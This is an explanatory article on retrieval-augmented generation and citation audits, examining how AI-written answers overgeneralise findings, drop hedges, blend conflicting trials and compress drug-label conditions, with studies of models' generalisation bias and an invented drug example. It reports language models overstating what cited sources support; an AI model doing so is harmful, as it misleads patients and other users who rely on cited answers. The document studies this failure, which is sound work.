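# Overgeneralised and Blended Answers from Retrieved Sources, and How Citation Audits Test Them

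## How retrieved passages become a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a collection of documents, such as the open web, a company's files or a library of medical papers, and a language model uses those passages to write an answer. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A language model on its own has only the information from its training, so it cannot answer questions about yesterday's news or a client's contracts, and it cannot point to the passage behind a correct answer. For these reasons, RAG has become the default way to give a model outside knowledge, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026).

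Many RAG products attach citations to their answers so that readers can check them, but the cited document may not support the answer. When the model rewords its sources, it can apply a finding to a broader group than the researchers studied, leave out a condition or a "may", or merge two conflicting sources.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, which engineers usually call chunks, because a whole document is too long to search well. By default, OpenAI's retrieval service for developers makes passages of 800 tokens, roughly 600 English words, and each passage repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. Because these cuts are based on length rather than meaning, they can separate sentences that belong together. The overlap helps only when those sentences are close to each other. If a document states a restriction on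 its first page and the finding it restricts on its twentieth, the two end up in different passages, and the search may return only one of them.

Some newer methods split a document where the topic shifts. Another, late chunking, processes the whole document before splitting it, so that the numerical representation of each passage reflects the surrounding text. This helps the search find the passage, but the model that writes the answer still receives only the passage itself.

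A retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question. Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Semantic search converts the question and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another, and ranks the passages by how close they are to the question. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" has no keyword overlap with the question but the highest semantic similarity, 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the most keyword overlap, 40%, and the lowest semantic similarity, 28%. Many systems run both searches and merge the rankings. Both methods favor passages on the topic without checking whether they are correct or agree with one another, so a system can retrieve one trial that found a benefit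 and another that found none.

A second model may then reorder the candidate passages, and some systems also prune or summarise them to save space. If a summary omits a qualifier, that qualifier never reaches the model that writes the answer.

In the usual last step, software pastes the passages and the question into the model's prompt. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results unless the developer asks for more, and its sample instruction is to give a "concise answer" based on the sources. Ten full passages come to about 8,000 tokens. Writing a three-sentence answer therefore requires choosing what to keep and leaving out nearly all of that text.

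In agentic systems, the model also controls the search. Given Google's search tool, a Gemini model determines whether a search would improve the answer, generates one or more queries, and writes a response from the results. Other agents search repeatedly, basing each new query on the previous results. Tang and colleagues treat these as the same stages under different control, and the model still writes the final answer from retrieved passages.

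### Two ways of attaching citations

Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that this pipeline produces citations only if developers add a mechanism for them. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) sort these mechanisms by when they add the citations.

In generation-time citation, the model writes the citation markers along with the text, choosing each one based on the words so far and the passages in its prompt. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of the Claude models that works this way. Software first divides the documents into sentences, which are the smallest unit the model can cite. The response then arrives as stretches of text, each of which may come with a list of the sentences meant to support it.

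In post-hoc citation, the model drafts the whole answer first, and a second pass finds evidence for each statement. The second pass may run a new search for every claim or use the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns, to trace the text back to its sources. According to *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), this takes more computation than writing and citing in a single pass, but it works with models that have had no special training, whereas the single pass depends on the model handling the citation format precisely.

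Developers can sometimes choose when citations are added. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes an "accurate" mode, which adds them once the answer is complete, and a "fast" mode, which inserts them as the text appears but makes them slightly less precise. In another variant, which *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls attribution-first, the model selects its evidence before it writes anything.

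Products also differ in what a citation points to. Anthropic's citations can point to a single sentence, while Google's link part of the answer to a web address, and the reader has to find the relevant lines on the page. A single sentence is quicker to check, but the condition that limits it is often in the next sentence, so a reader who checks only the cited one can miss it.

### Claim, support, contradiction

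One sentence of an answer can contain several statements, some right and some wrong, so checkers work with individual claims. A claim is one statement in an answer, small enough to be true or false on its own, with its qualifiers kept. Stating a claim on its own may require adding context. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, use the example of a chatbot that answers a question about the musician George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that without context. The full claim is that Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out.

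Rashkin and colleagues propose that a passage P backs a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The passage need not contain the words of the statement. For example, a passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 backs a correct statement of his age at the release, since the age follows by subtraction. P may also be a set of passages that back the statement only in combination.

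For claims with conditions and hedges, the test needs a strict reading. A passage supports a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim, including its scope and certainty. In Cohere's demonstration, a document states that emperor penguins live only in Antarctica, and one of the sample answers drops the "only". The document still supports that answer, because the weaker statement follows from the stronger one. A document stating that emperor penguins live in Antarctica would not support an answer that added "only". Whether an omission matters therefore depends on whether it weakens or strengthens the claim.

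A passage contradicts a claim if a reader who accepts the passage must reject the claim. Many passages neither support nor contradict a claim, so they give no evidence either way. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses the same three-way division. It is a collection of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or "not enough info". Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to treat Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer as refuting the claim "Shakira is Canadian", though many people would, because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not mention Canada. Their rule for "supported" required only "strong reason to believe" the claim, which is looser than requiring that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim. The difference matters in medicine, where one small positive trial might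 give a hopeful reader strong reason to believe that a drug works without obliging anyone to accept it.

### True, supported, or taken from the passage

Whether a passage supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other evaluations. A claim that faithfully repeats a mistaken document is therefore supported even though it is false, and a true claim is unsupported if it cites the wrong document.

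A cited document can support a claim even if the model did not take the claim from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a system that answers "Berlin" when a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The answer is true whichever document the system cites, but only the first supports it. Even a citation to the first document may not show where the answer came from. A model hardly needs a document to name Germany's capital, so it may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then attached a matching document, and the printed answer would look the same. A citation added in a second pass cannot show that the answer relied on the source, because the draft was finished before the search for evidence began. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in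 *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, conclude that evidence of reliance has to come from an intervention, such as altering the source and seeing whether the answer changes.

When the cited passages do not support an answer, the fault can lie in the citation or in the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych illustrate this with a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a system gives this date but cites only the second document and an irrelevant one, the citation is at fault, and citing the first document as well fixes it. If a system answers "1960", the answer is at fault, because no combination of the documents supports that date. Overgeneralised and blended claims are also faults in the answer, so they can only be fixed by changing the claim.

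### An invented example

The drug Orvelin, its label and its trials are invented. A user asks whether Orvelin works for colitis, a bowel inflammation that tends to relapse, and the retriever returns three passages.

> **Passage A, from the drug's label:** Use Orvelin for colitis only in adults after an earlier treatment has failed. There are no data in patients with severe kidney disease.
>
> **Passage B, from a small trial:** In a six-month trial of 40 adults with colitis, patients on Orvelin had fewer relapses than patients on placebo. Orvelin may reduce relapses.
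>
> **Passage C, from a later trial:** In a twelve-month trial of 600 adults with colitis, patients on Orvelin had as many relapses as patients on placebo. Orvelin had no effect on relapses.

The model writes:

> Orvelin is a treatment for colitis (A). It reduces relapses (B), and trials of more than 600 adults showed an effect over twelve months (B, C).

The answer is fluent and every part of it has a citation. It contains three claims, and the passages support none of them.

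| Words in the answer | Nearest words in the passages | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "a treatment for patients with colitis" | A: "for colitis only in adults after an earlier treatment has failed" | Overgeneralisation, which means stating something for more people, times or situations than the source does. The claim now takes in children, adults who have tried nothing else, and patients with severe kidney disease. |
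| "reduces relapses" | B: "may reduce relapses" | Certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds. A tentative finding from 40 people has become a fact. |
| "an effect over twelve months in trials of more than 600 adults" | B: "fewer relapses"; C: "twelve-month trial of 600 adults", "no effect" | Blending, which joins parts of sources that disagree into a claim that none of them makes. The benefit comes from B. The duration and nearly all the patients come from C, which found no benefit. |

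As with Shakira's citizenship, Passage A offers no evidence either way on whether Orvelin harms patients with severe kidney disease or is safe for them. Because the answer refers only to "patients", it appears to permit the drug's use in this group too.

An answer that the passages do support is not hard to write:

> Orvelin is for adults with colitis whose earlier treatment has failed, and there are no data on its use in severe kidney disease (A). A small six-month trial suggested it may reduce relapses (B), but a later twelve-month trial of 600 adults found no effect (C).

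It takes 41 words where the first version took 24, and it leaves the user with a less satisfying reply.

Suppose the first answer had also claimed that Orvelin halves the length of hospital stays. A reader who opened the three passages would find nothing about hospitals and would know that the model had made the claim up. The errors in the table are harder to catch, because a reader who looks up each phrase will find it or something very close to it. "Colitis", "relapses", "effect" and "twelve months" all have counterparts in the passages, and "more than 600" is the correct sum of the two trials. But the answer leaves out "only", "may" and "no", and to notice that, the reader has to compare whole sentences and look for missing words.

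## Overgeneralisation: when the answer claims more than the source

The scope of a claim is the range of people, times and situations it covers. An answer often overgeneralises by leaving out details that limit this scope, such as the number of patients, the dose or the length of the trial. For example, if a source says "Patients on Orvelin had fewer relapses in a six-month trial of 40 adults" and the answer shortens this to "Orvelin reduces relapses", the answer makes a much wider claim than the source.

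*DeepFact* (2026) includes a taxonomy of errors in AI-written research reports. One category, "over-scope leap", covers claims that go beyond the population, task or field of the evidence. Another, "conditional collapse", covers claims that lose a necessary condition, such as "in low-resource settings". The main source for counts of how often models widen a claim is an experiment by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), reported in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They asked ten models to summarise scientific texts and looked for three specific changes of wording.

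### Three ways to widen a finding

One form of overgeneralisation turns a statement about a specific group into a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached. "Children like sweets", for example, doesn't specify whether some, most or all children do. One abstract in the experiment covered patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. More of them developed blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on another drug, enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3's output turned this into the claim that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, omitting the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period.

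A summary can also overgeneralise by changing the past tense to the present. Researchers reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The change turns a result about the people in the trial into a claim about people in general.

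A model can also turn a description into a recommendation. One abstract described the study's results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them. Researchers may have held back from such advice because one study was not enough to justify it.

In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, young people with type 2 diabetes took 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week, some of them alongside other diabetes drugs. Their blood sugar control through 26 weeks was better than with placebo, and their body mass index did not change. LLaMA 3.3's output described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. This omits the dose, the duration, the comparison with placebo and the lack of effect on body mass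 index, and adds the word "safe", which was not in the original conclusion.

### The experiment

Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent from each of eight journals as of December 2023. Half came from the medical journals *The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *BMJ*, and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full articles on clinical studies from the same four medical journals. For each article, they also had an expert's summary from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research for clinicians.

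The models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of articles. Four were already in wide use in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. The researchers tested the other six in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All ten are now several generations old.

The study used three prompts. The simple prompt was just a request for a summary. The "systematic" prompt included an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The "accuracy" prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

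Two researchers then labelled every source text and every summary. They labelled a text "generalised" if at least one of its result claims was a generic, used the present tense or made a recommendation, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, independently labelled 100 of them. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

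Across all models, the odds that a summary was generalised were twice the odds for the original abstracts, but the models differed greatly. The table gives the results for the six newer models on the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were themselves generalised.

| Model | Generalised summaries, simple prompt | Net rise over the 20 abstracts | Summaries that broadened | Summaries that narrowed | Broadened with the accuracy prompt |
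|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 48 | 3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 | 26 | 5 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 | 22 | 2 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 8 |

On the same abstracts and with the same prompt, the net rise was 31 for LLaMA 2, 30 for GPT-4 Turbo and 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Claude 2 had a net fall of 1. Newer models therefore tended to do worse than older ones from the same developer, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that training on human ratings may be the cause, since raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to precise, hedged ones.

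The Claude models had the lowest rates, and the paper recommends them for summarising science. None of the three differed significantly from the original abstracts. But the advantage of the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is smaller than this suggests, because it doubled the number of generalised texts from 20 to 40, almost exactly as ChatGPT-4.5 did. The paper counts ChatGPT-4.5 among six models that were significantly worse than the abstracts (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among those that were not (p = 0.064). Neither p-value is below the 0.025 threshold that the paper's methods section sets for this analysis.

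### What "26 to 73%" counts

According to the paper's abstract, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised "in 26–73% of cases". These percentages come from subtracting the number of generalised abstracts from the number of generalised summaries. With the simple prompt, 46 of DeepSeek's 100 summaries were generalised, against 20 of the abstracts, which gives the 26%. With the accuracy prompt, 93 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries were generalised, which gives the 73%.

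A net difference hides changes that cancel out. DeepSeek's 26 is the 29 summaries that broadened a restricted abstract minus the 3 that narrowed a generalised one. For these three models, 29 to 73% of summaries broadened their source, which is close to the net figures. The gap is larger for some older models. On all 200 abstracts, LLaMA 2 broadened 21.5% and narrowed 8.5%, for a net rise of 13%. Claude 2 broadened 5% and narrowed 6.5%, so its net figure is near zero even though 11.5% of its summaries changed the scope.

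The denominator in both measures also includes abstracts that were already generalised, which could not count as newly broadened. Only 80 of the 100 medical abstracts were restricted. LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt broadened 73 of those 80, or 91%. ChatGPT-4o with the simple prompt broadened 48, or 60%.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item about the experiment, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The number happens to be right as a share of changed summaries, because LLaMA 3.3 narrowed none in that condition. But "inaccurate" overstates the finding, because the researchers compared wordings and did not assess whether the broader claims were false.

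The label "generalised" also mostly measures tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break the changes down by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, exactly as many summaries went from restricted to generalised as went from past to present tense. The definitions would produce this match, since generics are in the present tense. New recommendations were rare, at 1 to 10 per 200 summaries.

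As a result, minor and serious changes count the same. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison. That counts as one overgeneralisation, and so does the dulaglutide sentence, which left out nearly everything a doctor would need.

### Prompts, temperature and the comparison with experts

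Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised summary to 1.9 times those with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek changed most, from 29 broadened summaries to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved from 14 to 8. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the effect may resemble people thinking of a pink elephant because someone told them not to. The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall, although it raised DeepSeek's count to 51 and lowered LLaMA 3.3's to 57.

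These results come from only three prompts and may depend on their exact wording. Rollwage, an outside commentator in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, had a larger effect. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. Research on lost hedges, however, has found the opposite effect of such settings. Chat websites usually do not let users change the temperature, so most people cannot use this remedy. Summaries from those websites did not differ significantly from summaries at 0.7.

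The comparison with human experts used the 100 full articles. The experts' summaries, from *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The models' summaries were significantly more generalised than both the articles (odds ratio 6.72) and the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The odds of generalising are the number of generalised texts divided by the number of restricted ones. An odds ratio of 4.85, which the paper's abstract describes as "nearly five times more likely", therefore does not mean that the models generalised in nearly five times as many summaries. If the experts had generalised in 30 of 100 summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68 of 100, a little more than twice as many. The same caution applies to LLaMA 3.3's abstract summaries, which the paper describes as 39 times more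 likely to be generalised. With the simple prompt, the number of generalised texts rose from 20 to 89.

The 4.85 also averages results from models that differed widely. Four of the six sets of article summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo and the others from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek; none came from a Claude model. The odds ratio against the experts was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might exaggerate more.

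### How people and models read generics

How much a generic misleads depends on what readers take it to mean. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent journal articles. Six were generics ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six were in the past tense, and six had a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Across participants, every conclusion appeared in all three forms. Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to do something with it, such as share it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

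People and models together rated generics as applying more widely than past-tense versions, by 0.36 points, and more widely than hedged versions, by 0.30. But psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so the caution seems to come from knowing the field rather than from having an advanced degree. A psychologist who writes "asking more questions increases interpersonal liking" may therefore mean a narrower claim than the public understands.

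The models gave the highest ratings, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would. ChatGPT-5's ratings of how widely generics applied were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. The differences were larger for credibility, at 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek.

The participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant, medium-sized treatment effect. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, preferring "this study suggests" in 56% of its answers. These preferences are consistent with models writing many generics, but survey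 answers do not establish why a model drops a qualifier when summarising.

Laypeople rated past-tense conclusions only somewhat lower than generics, and much higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" may therefore do lay readers little extra harm, because they were already generalising from "reduced". Since tense changes account for so much of the 2025 experiment's count, the count probably overstates how many summaries would mislead lay readers. For the same reason, putting every summary into the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommended to developers in 2025, may not protect the public much.

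### Is broader wording an error?

People overgeneralise too. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue that scientists automatically extend findings from a sample to a population, often without noticing and without enough evidence. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how researchers report AI evaluations, gives an invented but realistic example in which a team tests one small model with minimal prompting and concludes in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

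In the 2025 experiment, 108 of the 200 original abstracts (54%) were already generalised by the researchers' own criteria. Only 20 of these came from medical journals, so the other 88 were among the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts. A model trained on such writing could well have learned to generalise in the same way. The newer models' high rates come from medical abstracts, which are unusually restrained. Abstracts from journals like *Nature* and *Science* left little room for further generalisation.

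A generic claim can also be justified. After dozens of large trials, "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is a fair statement, and "reduced the risk in this trial" would be too cautious. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that warranted generalisations are essential to science, and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, uses this to object to the experiment. He argues that abstracts are deliberately short, cautious and defensible, while readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. Scientists routinely go further in their discussion sections than the wordings the experiment counted as errors. The experiment therefore measures how closely models stick to a text, and cannot separate exaggeration from ordinary inference. Grawitch adds that the paper's own discussion section goes well beyond the wording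 comparisons it reports.

He is right that the experiment does not measure false or unreasonable claims. His argument about abstracts is weaker. The full articles contain discussion sections, and the models' summaries were still far more generalised than the articles. Abstracts may not be the most cautious part of a paper either. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion scored lowest, below both the abstract and the conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections scored about the same. These ratings concern strength rather than scope, they come from one model with no human check, and all eight journals belong to one publisher. Still, they don't support the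 idea that scientists are most careful in the abstract. A model that copies an abstract faithfully could even state the result more strongly than the paper as a whole does.

Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated the point about purpose. They argue that when a user asks only for a summary of a given text, the summary should be judged against that text, and any change of scope is a problem even if the broader claim is true. The researchers who wrote the text may have chosen narrower wording because they lacked evidence for a broader claim. This argument suits Peters and Chin-Yee's own tests, in which they prompted only for summaries and explicitly demanded accuracy in one prompt, but it applies less well when a user asks what a study means for patients like her.

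Most of this dispute doesn't arise for answers with citations, because the cited passage has to support the full scope of the claim. To generalise from a trial, an answer can state that the trial found an effect in 40 adults and that the effect may extend to others, with the citation attached only to the finding. Writing "Orvelin reduces relapses" with a citation to a single trial presents the model's inference as the trial's result, even if the inference is reasonable.

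### From summaries to answers with several sources

All the 2025 results come from summarisation, in which a model condenses one text. In RAG, the model answers a question using several passages. Whether the rates carry over to RAG depends on a few conditions.

For an answer to overgeneralise from the retrieved passages, those passages have to include the limits on the finding. If the limits are in a passage the search did not return, the answer may match its source passage and still overstate the document. The model also has to reword its sources, since an answer made of quotations keeps their tense and numbers. Finally, the model has to overgeneralise when it answers questions, as it does when asked to summarise. The tendency may well be stronger with questions, because people tend to ask in generics. The natural reply to "Does Orvelin work for colitis?" is "Orvelin works for colitis".

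Finally, an answer overgeneralises only if the other passages don't justify the broader claim. If five trials in different countries all found the same effect, a generic claim that overstates each trial may be a fair conclusion from all five. Comparing the answer with one source at a time, as the 2025 coders did, would wrongly count that conclusion as an error.

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-shift coding on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the experiment's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. He used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and calls the test anecdotal.

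*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest larger test. It covers seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. "Smoothing" means drawing a conclusion that the documents partly support but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent collects supporting evidence from all the cited documents, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Unlike the 2025 coding, this method allows several sources together to justify a broad claim.

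A score of 3 or more marks a materially misleading claim. Depending on the set of questions, 23 to 32% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored that high, compared with 45 to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had an advantage in 2025 but not here, although the task and the measure are different. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator who scored a sample gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the scoring model had rated that high.

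Singha Roy and colleagues describe "scope expansion" as one of three recurring patterns but do not count it separately. In their example, a report states that models based on self-attention, a common design in AI, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. These advantages appear only in particular comparisons in the cited documents, and such models can be more prone to overfitting when training data is limited. Smoothing was more pronounced in responses to questions about which of two approaches was more promising and to requests for an overview of a topic.

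The systems overgeneralised partly because they rarely opened the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters and so little room for limitations. The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both.

| Condition | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
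|---|---|---|
| Web search as usual | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, whereas the 2025 accuracy prompt made results worse. Both the models and the wording differed, so it is unclear which explains the opposite results. The gain was largest when the model also had the text that stated the limits.

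Even with the source's text, a model can recognise a limit and still leave it out of its answer. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted papers, which he removed from the search results, so the right answer was no. In 43 cases, the models presented a related paper as answering the question fully or in all but one respect. In 34 of these cases, the paper differed from the question in several important respects. One paper, for example, covered different privacy settings and used far more data on each person. When the models checked the same papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims.

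A separate check can also miss overgeneralised claims if it is lenient about scope. *ScientistCrew* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that write scientific papers and audit their own claims. People who checked five finished papers by hand found almost no wrong numbers, but each paper still had one or two sentences that claimed a result for more methods or settings than the study had covered. In one run, the automatic auditor approved the sentence "Wrong training labels can cost a linear classifier accuracy" based on an experiment with logistic regression, one kind of linear classifier. The experiment supports the sentence if it means that this can happen to some linear classifier, but not if it means linear classifiers in general, as many readers would assume.

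## Drug labels: when conditions of use are compressed away

A broad claim about a trial can be a fair inference, but an answer that widens the wording of a US drug label is harder to defend. Before a company can sell a prescription drug, reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide how far the evidence extends, and the label records their decision. According to FDA's *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018), a draft guidance for drug companies, the approved population can be broader or narrower than the one in the trials. If a trial enrolled adults of certain ages and nothing suggests that the drug is unsafe or ineffective at other adult ages, the label should read "in adults". If a trial enrolled everyone with a disease but only patients with a certain genetic marker benefited, FDA may approve the drug for those patients alone.

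### What each part of a label means

The rule in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, sets the headings of a prescription drug label and their order. Five parts of the label describe who should take the drug and at what risk. The definitions of these parts below come from the 2018 draft and from FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011).

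| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Usually a risk so serious compared with the benefit that doctors must consider it before prescribing, a serious risk that careful use can reduce, or a restriction on the drug's distribution or use. |
| Indication | The disease and the patients FDA has approved the drug for, including conditions such as the failure of an earlier treatment. |
| Limitation of use | A reasonable concern or uncertainty about the drug's benefits or risks, usually in a group of patients who should generally not take it. |
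| Contraindication | A situation in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit, so the patient should not take the drug. |
| Warnings and precautions | Serious or otherwise important harms, and ways to prevent or manage them. There must be reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, but not proof. |

A small change of wording can move a statement from one part of the label to another. For contraindications, FDA prefers "is contraindicated in" to "should not be used in". It also tells companies to keep "Do not use" out of the warnings, because the phrase implies a contraindication. Suppose Orvelin's label warned of kidney damage and recommended regular blood tests. An answer that shortened this to "Do not use Orvelin if you have kidney disease" would turn the warning into a contraindication, and could deter patients who would do well on the drug with monitoring. The opposite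 mistake is to shorten a contraindication to "use with caution". FDA advises against this phrase even in warnings because it is ambiguous and uninformative.

Restrictions can also be hard to spot. The invented Orvelin label in the first section had the word "only" in its indication, but FDA recommends leaving that word out because a clearly worded indication doesn't need it. One of its model indications is for rheumatoid arthritis "in adult patients who have had an inadequate response to TNF antagonist therapy". The phrase makes the drug a second choice after TNF antagonists, which block a protein involved in inflammation. Because the phrase reads like background detail, a model writing a concise answer could easily cut it.

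Labels leave some restrictions unstated. If a drug reduces the risk of rejection after a heart transplant, FDA does not want the label to include a limitation about the lack of data on lung transplants unless there is a specific reason for concern. An answer that recommends the drug for "transplant patients" would then not contradict the label, so a checker would reject it only by asking whether the label supports the full claim.

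FDA also advises companies not to restate contraindications as limitations of use, and to cross-reference details that appear elsewhere in the label rather than repeat them. A search for what a drug treats may therefore return the indication without any of the contraindications.

### Shortening a label

The 2018 draft includes model wordings for a placeholder drug, DRUG-X. In one, the drug is approved for high blood pressure in "adults and pediatric patients 1 year of age and older". The limitation of use below it states that the drug "can adversely affect kidney development" in younger patients, and refers to two other sections for details. A one-sentence summary might be "DRUG-X treats high blood pressure in adults and children."

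That sentence leaves out the minimum age, the risk to the kidneys and the references to further information. This puts infants at risk, because a parent or a hurried doctor could take "children" to include them. The minimum age alone might mean only that nobody had studied the drug in infants. FDA adds a limitation to show there is a real concern about using the drug in that group.

Three more of FDA's model wordings can lose important conditions in the same way. The short versions are invented.

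| Label wording, in brief | Short version | What was lost | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers cholesterol alongside diet in adults with certain lipid disorders. Its effect on cardiovascular illness and death "has not been determined". | "DRUG-X lowers cholesterol." | The diet, the patient group and the unknown effect on heart disease | A patient who chooses it over a similar drug that has been shown to protect the heart |
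| Treats migraine attacks in adults. Several trials "failed to establish the effectiveness" of the drug for preventing them. | "DRUG-X is for migraine." | The difference between treating an attack and preventing one | Someone who takes it every day for prevention |
| Manages high uric acid in adults with tumour lysis syndrome, a complication of cancer. Antibodies may neutralise the drug after more than one course. | "DRUG-X controls uric acid in tumour lysis syndrome." | The age group and the possible loss of effect | A patient who relies on a second course |

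"DRUG-X lowers cholesterol" could pass a citation check against the indication, especially if the user had asked about an adult with the indicated disorder. The answer is still misleading because many readers will assume that lower cholesterol means fewer heart attacks, and it omits the sentence that would have corrected them.

### FDARxBench

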